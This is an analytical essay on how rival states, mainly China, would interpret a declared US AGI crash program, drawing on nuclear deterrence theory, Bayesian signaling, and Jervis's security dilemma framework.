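# How rival states would read a declared national AGI crash program

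## What a declared national AGI program would be, and why a rival would fear it

A national AGI crash program would be a state-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. It would put speed first and concentrate money, people and computing power on that one goal. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Since 2024 several American writers and one official commission have argued for something like it, mainly as protection against China. But if the Chinese government believed that the program might succeed, it could see the program as a bid for lasting dominance and might try to stop it by sabotage or force.

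The United States and China are the main case because the proposals are American and were written with China in mind as the rival.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The political scientist James Fearon finds such descriptions unhelpful. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he calls them placeholders, because people can't define something they can't yet conceive of, and he prefers to ask what such a system could not do.

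The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, which would be even better at it, and the same loop could extend to chip design and production. Researchers call the very fast progress this would produce an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people in the field now expect AGI within a decade. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement, production and daily practice before it changes an economy or an army.

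A rival would fear another country's head start if it could lead to a decisive advantage, a lead so large and lasting that other states could no longer resist its holder, even with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for superintelligence to confer one, military capability would have to jump extremely fast. If it grew gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity, or would see where the project was heading and interfere. Superintelligence would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. AGI alone might meet neither condition, because a country might benefit from it mainly by spreading it through the economy, which other countries can do too.

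In the study of war, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. The same thing can happen between neighbors. Suppose one household buys a large, fierce dog after a burglary, so the family next door, which has small children and a low fence, buys a gun. Both households now feel less safe, though neither wanted a quarrel.

The other idea is the distinction between preventive and preemptive action. A state acts preventively when it uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from growing stronger later. It acts preemptively when it uses force because it thinks the rival is about to attack. An attack on an unfinished AGI project would normally be preventive, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to an AGI race. Katzke and Futerman use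 the word "preemptive" but mean this kind of attack.

### The proposals and their defensive reasons

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Katzke and Futerman treat as a leading statement of the case for an American project modeled on the Manhattan Project. His argument rests on the premise that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that those who have it will dominate those who do not.

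Katzke and Futerman reconstruct the rest of the case from several advocates. If the first state to build superintelligence can dominate the others, the advocates argue, the United States must not come second to an adversary. They expect a race whatever Washington does, and think that trusting an international agreement may be dangerously naive. They conclude that a coalition of democracies should build superintelligence first and use its lead to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian states armed with the same technology. Aschenbrenner titled his chapter on the subject "The free world must prevail". Katzke and Futerman consider this reasoning defensive, because its advocates want to keep an adversary from gaining the advantage and do not argue for expansion or hegemony.

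Some of the advocates' language is harder to read as purely defensive. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies should "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and held out the prospect of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without a military equal. Katzke and Futerman say that passages like this give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry about their security.

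In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". A reader in Beijing who saw only that sentence would find a race to acquire AGI and a comparison with the atomic bomb, but nothing about protection. But the Commission can only advise, and Katzke and Futerman noted a month later that the proposal had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy. They wrote that the prevailing view in Washington was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China. People can hold that view without wanting a race to superintelligence.

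Some people who want the United States to lead in AGI also criticized the Manhattan Project as a model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, compare it with the Apollo program. Each cost roughly 0.4 percent of US national output a year, or $100 billion in today's terms. But the military ran the Manhattan Project in secret and for a single use, while Apollo was a public, civilian program whose guidance and propulsion technology had both civilian and military uses. Chessen and Martell want an Apollo-style program for AGI. They think the example of the atomic bomb has led people to believe, mistakenly, that AGI will be a "wonder weapon", decisive by its mere existence. They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology, whose value depends on how widely a country applies it.

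They also doubt that the United States would win the contest that a Manhattan-style program might start. Progress in AI currently depends on data centers and electricity, and China is good at expanding both. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and by their figures it adds power generation five times as fast as the United States does. American export controls on advanced chips help the United States, though China has workarounds, such as using older chips in larger numbers.

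### What the United States has declared

President Donald Trump has described AI development as a race. Between November 2025 and October 2026, he made three announcements that a distant observer could mistake for the program the Commission wanted.

The earliest was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order's opening lines, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he declared the country to be "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He said the mission was meant to speed up scientific discovery, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. Its tasks fit that purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* lists among them a survey of federal computing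 resources, including the national laboratories' supercomputers, and a catalog of datasets for AI-enabled research, due within 120 days. The administration also claimed the mission would benefit national security through new materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. Still, the Genesis Mission is mainly a plan to do science with AI, whereas a crash program would use the same computers to make AI itself more capable as fast as possible.

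The second announcement sounds more dramatic than the first but changes less. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, so software that flags suspicious tax returns would count. In a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House said the old name understated what the technology can do.

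The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, but it did not set up a research project. As a result of the order, American officials now call all AI "Super Intelligence", a term strategists reserve for a technology that might overturn the balance of power. A foreign analyst who reads that Washington intends to lead in "Super Intelligence" has to work out whether it means AI in general or that technology.

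The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, comes closest to a crash program in name. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he put Clayton in charge of the group, which answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its members also include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. Its mandate is to coordinate the work of the federal agencies so that the country, in Trump's words, "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton gave a defensive reason, which Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* repeats from the Wall Street Journal. He said that not being first increases the risks from adversaries, and that being first would put the country in a better position to deal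 with them. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument.

The Force's work is administrative. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be. Under its charter, as the Journal described it, the Force will review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, recommend improvements within existing legal powers, and leave risk management mainly to industry. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it will not operate as a research laboratory. A crash program for superintelligence would need a technical goal and the means to pursue it, and the reported charter provides neither.

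Later developments followed the same pattern. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases in which foreign states misuse the technology. In early December AI companies and government officials discussed how to carry out the voluntary safety accord the companies had signed in September. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies promised internal monitoring teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent oversight committee that would meet by 31 January 2027.

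Together, these steps amount to a declared intention to stay ahead. Trump believes the United States is already ahead. "We have a very big lead," he told executives on 29 September, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, this is the pursuit of a general technological lead, and the crash program for superintelligence remains a proposal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

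### How superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence

A state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal has little reason to fear conquest today. An attacker could not count on destroying all of the state's weapons, and those that survived would be enough to ruin the attacker's cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after an attack a secure second strike. Katzke and Futerman give the example that the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city to do so. In a 1990 joint statement, Moscow and Washington gave priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would have a motive to launch one.

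Fearon uses North Korea to show how well nuclear weapons protect a state. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before 1945, such a country could not have defended itself against a determined great power without the support of another. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up despite having a much larger arsenal. Fearon explains that nuclear weapons have this effect because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. He compares earlier wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side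 can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome.

A state that could take away a rival's second strike could attack it without facing nuclear retaliation, and some writers think superintelligence could make this possible. Submarines survive because they are hard to find underwater, and mobile missile launchers survive because they keep moving. A superintelligent system might combine enough sensor data to locate all of them at once, allowing an attacker to destroy them together. It might also break into the enemy's command and communications networks and keep the order to retaliate from arriving. Finally, it might perfect missile defense, which would stop the few missiles that were launched. These methods would reinforce one another, since a first strike that destroyed most of the missiles would leave fewer for the defense to stop.

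Katzke and Futerman argue that if an American project could plausibly break deterrence, a nuclear-armed adversary would be rational to see it as a threat to its existence. The adversary might then prefer a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, to the certainty of permanent inferiority, even though the attack could lead to war. The attack would have to come before the project was finished, because deterrence would no longer work afterwards if superintelligence gave a decisive advantage. Some writers expect the threat of sabotage to deter such projects altogether, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

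### Fearon's reply

Fearon thinks the threatened state could defeat every one of these methods. His main argument is that an attacker could not be confident of success. To disarm a nuclear power, it would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. As a rough illustration, if a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 percent of the time, it would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Backup systems would improve the odds, but no one could test whether they had improved them enough.

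The defender can also make the search harder, for example with decoys. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

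Fearon recommends protecting command systems from intrusion by isolating them from outside networks much more strictly than now, and by securing the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random code tables on paper. Even if an attacker disabled a command system, the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government.

He thinks perfect missile defense would be even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway in orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys would multiply the number of targets. A state that lost hope of getting its missiles through could instead send a bomb near a port by uncrewed submarine, or smuggle one in as traffickers do with drugs. Russia's worry about American missile defense appears to have contributed to its development of Poseidon,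 a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

Fearon makes an exception for AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons. He does not know what could be done in that case, though he adds that nuclear deterrence might then not be among the five worst problems. Otherwise, he concludes, sudden wonder weapons are not likely enough to justify either an intensive arms race or an attack to stop one. If he is right, much of the defensive case for a crash program also fails, because the United States would still have its own deterrent if it came second.

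Fearon argues persuasively that an attacker could never be sure of success, but a defence planner in Beijing would find this less reassuring. He concedes that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against nuclear forces as they stand now, before the other side has responded, and the responses have dangers of their own. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. A bomb hidden in a rival's harbor creates a constant risk of catastrophe. The countermeasures also take time to build. There would be enough time in a slow contest, but there might not be after an intelligence explosion, and Fearon thinks it plausible that shorter timelines would bring more panicked decisions.

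A rival can fear an American AGI program without fearing for its survival. Fearon expects the nuclear balance to protect a state's core and its government, but AGI could still help decide fights over less vital territory. In his example, China uses AGI-assisted targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, but Chinese planners can imagine the United States doing the same to their forces. He guesses that AGI would favor the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves. That would not reassure a government that claims the territory and wants to keep the option of taking it.

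Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress toward AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate, which outsiders will probably find hard to judge.

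## What an announcement tells a rival about intent

A government that declared a national AGI program would tell its rivals that it considers AGI feasible and close enough to justify a huge effort, and that it wants to gain something by getting there first. Rivals would have fairly good evidence on feasibility, but they would have to guess what the government wanted AGI for.

The program itself would be evidence that AGI is feasible. A government can question the leading laboratories about unpublished results, and it has intelligence on other countries' progress. If it then committed money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, officials elsewhere who had dismissed AGI would find their position harder to defend. Rendall and colleagues think such disbelief currently reduces the risk of preventive war, because policymakers who have never dealt with a superintelligent system are likely to treat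 it as science fiction.

Katzke and Futerman name three situations in which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its adversaries don't understand what superintelligence could do, it keeps the project secret, or its adversaries believe they can win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. A public announcement would give up secrecy anyway and alert adversaries to the stakes. Only the third situation would remain, a race close enough that adversaries still hope to win, and the announcing state couldn't count on winning it either.

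### How a rival would update its beliefs

How much the program should frighten a rival also depends on what kind of state announced it. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) separates greedy states from insecure ones. A greedy state would use superior power to gain more even if it were safe, while an insecure state wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military strength and showing resolve, but the same steps could make an insecure state more afraid.

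The rival can't observe what type of state the announcer is, so it has to infer this from what the announcer does. Work by Glaser and by Kydd (*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, 2000) suggests treating this inference as Bayesian updating. The rival starts with a belief about the announcer, sees an action, and revises that belief based on how likely each type of state would have been to take it.

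Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the announcer is expansionist. It also thinks that an expansionist state would announce a crash program with probability 0.8 and a security-seeking state with probability 0.4. Out of 100 such states, 30 would be expansionist, and 24 of those would announce. The other 70 would be security-seeking, and 28 of those would announce. So 24 of the 52 announcers would be expansionist, or 46 percent. In symbols, with E for "expansionist" and A for "announces":

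P(E | A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

The rival's belief has risen from 30 to 46 percent. If both types had been equally likely to announce, whether at 0.8 or any other probability, it would have stayed at 30 percent. An action changes the rival's belief about motives only if one type is more likely to take it than the other.

A moderate change in this belief can still greatly change the danger the rival sees. Suppose the announcement also raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the announcer will ever gain a decisive advantage from 10 to 20 percent. If that chance doesn't depend on the announcer's type, the chance of facing an expansionist state with a decisive advantage rises from 3 percent to about 9 percent.

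These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate real ones because there is no record of past AGI programs. The rival would find the 0.4 hardest to estimate, because it would have to judge how frightened a peaceful country might be. The table changes only that number.

| Chance that a security-seeking state would announce | Rival's belief afterwards that the announcer is expansionist |
|---|---|
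| 80% | 30% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 10% | 77% |

A Chinese official who understood how much Washington fears coming second would choose a figure near the top of the table and learn little from the announcement. An official who thought China had given nobody reason to fear it would choose one near the bottom and conclude, fairly confidently, that the United States was expansionist.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders who know their own aims are peaceful tend to assume that other states can see this. When another state arms against them, they conclude that it must have aggressive aims, since it can't really be afraid. The other state reasons the same way about their response, and hostility grows on both sides. Jervis called this the spiral model and contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which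 war comes from an aggressor who doubts that others will resist.

Glaser later objected that the two models leave out some kinds of adversary, most importantly the state that is both insecure and greedy. The example above leaves it out too, because it allows only two types. Many Chinese officials may believe that the United States is afraid of China and also wants to dominate it.

### The features a rival would weigh

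A rival would judge intent from the program's stated goal and deadlines, who runs it, how much of it is secret, and what the announcing country does to slow others down.

A stated goal of building superintelligence first is weaker evidence of motive than it seems. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, a frightened state has almost as much reason to want to be first as an ambitious one. So the more a rival believes in decisive advantage, the less it can infer about motive from the announcer's wish to be first, though it also has more to lose. A stated goal of dominance is more revealing, because a state could protect itself without dominating anyone.

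A program led by soldiers or spies would look threatening to rivals. The Super Intelligence Force is already a mild example, since its head, Clayton, is an intelligence chief. The reason could be innocent, because a government worried about theft or foreign AI programs would want its intelligence services involved. It would also have reason to keep the work secret, since a rival that stole the finished system would share the advantage. But secrecy would also hide evidence that could reassure a suspicious rival.

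A deadline for building AGI would suggest that the government had a particular danger or opportunity in mind. The rival would also know roughly how long it had to respond. The Super Intelligence Force's deadline is much less informative, because it is only for a report.

Denying chips to others is the one feature of a crash program that the United States has already put into practice on a large scale. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one motive was the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. A security-seeking government that feared a Chinese lead would have done the same. But nine years before the controls, Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) reported that some Chinese officials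 already regarded American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth".

An analyst who treats these features as separate pieces of evidence can easily overestimate the chance that the announcing state is expansionist. Suppose each of the five features is twice as likely to come from an expansionist state as from a security-seeking one. If the features were independent, seeing all five would raise the rival's estimate that the state is expansionist from 30 percent to 93 percent. But they aren't independent, because a government that is afraid of losing a race will tend to set a deadline, restrict exports, bring in its intelligence services and keep secrets. Once the rival has seen two or three of these features, the others add little evidence.

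### How the advocates' words would read in Beijing

Most of the writing in favor of an American program comes from people outside the government. If the government adopted their proposal, their essays would become some of the best available evidence of the program's purpose.

Aschenbrenner predicts "complete dominance" for the states that have superintelligence. As an argument for protection, this is a warning about what might happen to the United States if it lost. But a Chinese reader who knows that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win would read it as a description of what might happen to China.

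Amodei's 2024 essay could alarm Beijing more, because it outlines what democracies might do with their lead. In his "entente strategy", as Transformer describes it, allied countries would build up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, an idea he credited to a draft from the RAND research institute. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. The Chinese Communist Party would read that as a demand to give up power. The phrase "eternal 1991" supports that reading, since 1991 was also the year a ruling communist party lost its state. Amodei's reasons may still be defensive, since he has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

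In September 2026, Amodei called for less haste in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged global cooperation and industry coordination on the pace of progress. A Chinese analyst should give that some weight, particularly because he had argued for superiority two years earlier. But Amodei runs a company and has no military authority. Rendall and colleagues quote a New York Times report, published two days after the essay, in which President Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A suspicious reader could also see a call to slow down as the leader's attempt to keep its lead.

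Much of this language has an American audience. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018 while arguing against restrictions on American technology companies. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang was then running Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

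An administration asking Congress to fund a crash program would have an incentive to make the Chinese threat sound urgent in its testimony and to promise that the United States would win. Beijing would read that testimony too. If U.S. officials told the Chinese in private that the program was limited and defensive, the Chinese would have to decide which version to believe.

A careful analyst in Beijing would discount much of this, because an executive who wants a contract will talk about an AI war whatever the government intends. Chinese officials have also seen such self-interested rhetoric at home. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, accuses officials in both countries of using nationalist forces for political gain without controlling them well enough.

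The discount may not be large enough, because Jervis found that people tend to see another government's behavior as more centralized and planned than it is. A newspaper advertisement, a speech in Congress and a new export rule can then look like parts of one strategy. In this case, the talk and the policy are also actually connected. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies that stood to gain were lobbying for more by warning about China.

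### Why denials are cheap

If the president said that the program is purely defensive, the statement would be what political scientists call cheap talk. An expansionist president would say the same, since such a president has nothing to lose by it and it might keep the rival calm. If both types of president are equally likely to say it, the rival's belief stays at 46 percent.

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. If a security-seeking state would take some step with probability 0.5 and an expansionist one with probability 0.1, then 14 of the 28 security-seeking announcers in the example would take it, along with about 2 of the 24 expansionist ones. A rival that saw the step would lower the probability it assigns to the announcer being expansionist from 46 percent to about 15 percent. Limits on the program that outsiders could check might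 serve as such a signal.

For spending to reveal a government's intent, it has to cost a hostile government more than a benign one. A crash program is extremely expensive, but it would cost an expansionist government and a frightened one the same amount, so the spending would show that the government took AGI seriously but not why. Glaser, in a 1997 article that Yarhi-Milo quotes, argues that a military buildup can still convince an adversary that a state wants to expand for reasons other than security. By the same logic, it should do so only if the adversary thinks a merely frightened state would have built less.

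Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A state that wants to be left alone gains a lot if both sides hold back, so it may accept some risk to get there. An expansionist state gains less from mutual restraint and has less reason to take that risk. But if superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage, even a trustworthy state might find the risk too great, because it might never recover from a mistake.

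Costly signals can also fail because the other side doesn't read them as the sender expects. The political scientist Kai Quek studied this in three controlled experiments, published in 2016 and summarized on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. He randomly assigned some players high resolve, meaning a strong reason not to back down. Those players were more likely to spend resources to show it, as the theory predicts, but the receiving players gave way less often than the senders expected. The experiments concerned threats rather than reassurance, so they are indirect evidence here, but they give a reason to doubt that Beijing would understand an American gesture just because Washington gave something up to make it.

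### How leaders and intelligence agencies have judged intent

The Bayesian example treats the rival as a single reasoner who considers all the evidence. A real government has a leader, who has opinions and perhaps a personal impression of the other leader, and intelligence agencies with their own methods. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies each used. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

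Keren Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how states judge an adversary's intentions. One is that they look at its military capabilities, and another is that they look at its costly actions, such as invasions and treaties. Her own explanation, which she calls selective attention, is that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different things. Leaders pick out evidence that fits their beliefs or is vivid, especially impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence agencies rely on what they are good at measuring, which is usually weapons.

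Selective attention fitted the record best. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform his view of Soviet intentions and gave him a context for understanding Gorbachev's substantial concessions. Caspar Weinberger, his defense secretary, saw the same concessions and didn't change his mind. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed President Carter's beliefs, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, continued to think that the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Neville Chamberlain and others in the British government relied on their impressions of Hitler and on his private assurances, which required almost no sacrifice from him.

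The intelligence reports had a different weakness. American estimates used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used those predicted forces as evidence of Soviet intentions. British military intelligence judged whether Germany would go to war largely by when it would be ready. In April 1938 the Chiefs of Staff thought Germany would not be ready before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin expected war in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would then be at its peak. War came in September 1939, so the same kind of reasoning had produced one badly wrong estimate and one nearly exact one.

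If Chinese institutions work in a similar way, Xi Jinping and his intelligence services would judge an American crash program differently. The services would count data centers, chips and power plants, and could treat growth in those numbers as a sign of hostile intent. Xi would interpret their reports in light of his existing beliefs about the United States and his personal impressions of Trump. A warm meeting might therefore calm him more, and an insult might do more damage, than American officials trained in signaling theory would expect.

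Yarhi-Milo's findings carry over only partly. All three of her cases involve democracies judging nondemocratic adversaries, because the archives of nondemocracies are too thin for this kind of work. She also did not try to establish whether the observers were right. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so an agency that relies on counting might fall back on what it can see, such as buildings and budgets.

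One mildly encouraging conclusion is that the civilian leaders in her cases did not automatically assume the worst when an adversary built up its forces. The buildup prompted them to ask what the adversary wanted, and they looked to other evidence for the answer.

### Experiments in the United States and China

For *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek ran parallel survey experiments on members of the American and Chinese publics, giving comparable groups different versions of a question. They tested whether people fall into the reasoning behind the security dilemma, and whether making them consider the other side's point of view helps.

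Kertzer and his colleagues found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both countries. In his summary of the study, Kertzer adds that it was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents. Considering the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but it could lead to escalation as well as cooperation, and it could backfire when people saw a threat to their identity or goals.

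JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that many scholars and commentators believe leaders would cooperate more if they saw the world through their rivals' eyes, and that this idea informed the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations in Washington. The Bayesian example helps explain why perspective taking might not have that effect. Someone who imagines a frightened American will raise the 0.4 and become calmer. But someone who already thinks of Americans as hostile may imagine a hostile American, and so picture more clearly what the program could do to China.

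Another risk is mirror imaging, or assuming that the other side reasons as you would in its place. In a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) wants American policymakers to learn how patterns of judgment differ between the two countries. But she also warns about the risks of relying on perspective-taking and empathy as remedies.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies in surveys of both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to soften the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. A few sentences in a survey are a weak treatment, and years of inspections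 or trade might do more. A single presidential speech meant to reassure China would also be a weak treatment.

China may not feel less threatened as it grows stronger. Pomeroy finds in *The Damocles Delusion* that a sense of national power leads people to rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, and so to perceive greater threats. His evidence includes experiments in the United States and China and a survey of Russian elites.

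None of these surveys of the public can show what Xi or his advisers would conclude. Respondents read a short text, have no secret intelligence, and don't put their country at risk if they answer badly. Leaders also have advisers who may disagree with them and long experience with their rivals. But the gap between leaders and the public may be smaller than critics of such surveys think. Kertzer (2022) analyzed 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people given the same treatment, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

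Advisers might not correct a leader's first impression either. In a large experiment that Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues published in 2025, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when given new information. If the same pattern holds for judgments of hostile intent, which the experiment did not measure, the wording on the day of the announcement would matter more than later clarifications.

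## Why offensive and defensive aims are hard to tell apart

China would have less need to guess at American motives if it could see that an AGI program was useful only for defense. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but governments rarely have an equivalent, as Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

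An AGI program would pose a harder version of the same problem. The same AI system might repair a country's software, break into a rival's and help to design new weapons. A rival watching from outside could see the buildings and the power lines, but not which of these jobs the system was doing.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage. When defense has the advantage, a country that adds to its forces gains more safety than its neighbor loses, so both can be reasonably safe at once. When attack has it, the neighbor loses more than the country gains.

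Missiles show how a technical change can shift the advantage to the side that strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in hardened silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 100 destroys only 50 of the other's missiles and has none left. If each missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles are enough to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80. This invented example shows why Jervis worried about missiles with several independently aimed warheads. In a crisis, each side would gain a great deal by firing first.

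The other condition is whether the weapons that protect a country also allow it to attack. Forts and fixed guns can't cross a border, so a country that relied on them would threaten nobody, but tanks can help either to stop an invasion or to carry one out. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, peaceful governments can recognize each other by what they buy. They also get a warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban them.

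Some diplomats doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis accepts much of this. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. Still, he sides with the British foreign secretary John Simon, who replied that there can be clear cases on either side of a blurred line.

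The two conditions combine into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell offensive forces from defensive ones | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The security dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often be safe together |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Aggression can succeed, but arms purchases give warning of it | Peaceful states buy only defenses, and aggressors give themselves away |

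The safest world has strong defenses that look different from offensive weapons. In Jervis's nuclear example, both superpowers rely on missile submarines that nobody can find. The submarine missiles of the 1970s could destroy cities in retaliation, but they were probably not accurate enough to hit many military targets, and they were no use for finding other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other side's missiles.

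If someone found a good way to hunt submarines, attack would gain the advantage. Outsiders could still tell offensive from defensive aims, because hunting submarines takes special equipment, and a peaceful government could show restraint by not building it. Jervis still expected trouble, because a government would want to study submarine hunting to learn whether its own submarines were safe, and it would probably underestimate how threatening this looked.

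Robert Jervis thought that in most periods of history, defense was stronger than attack but hard to distinguish from it. Fortifications favor the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that support them can also advance. Under these conditions, governments can't learn much about a neighbor's aims from the kind of weapons it buys, though they can learn something from the amount. When Mussolini said in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, Neville Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully and asked what the additional weapons were for.

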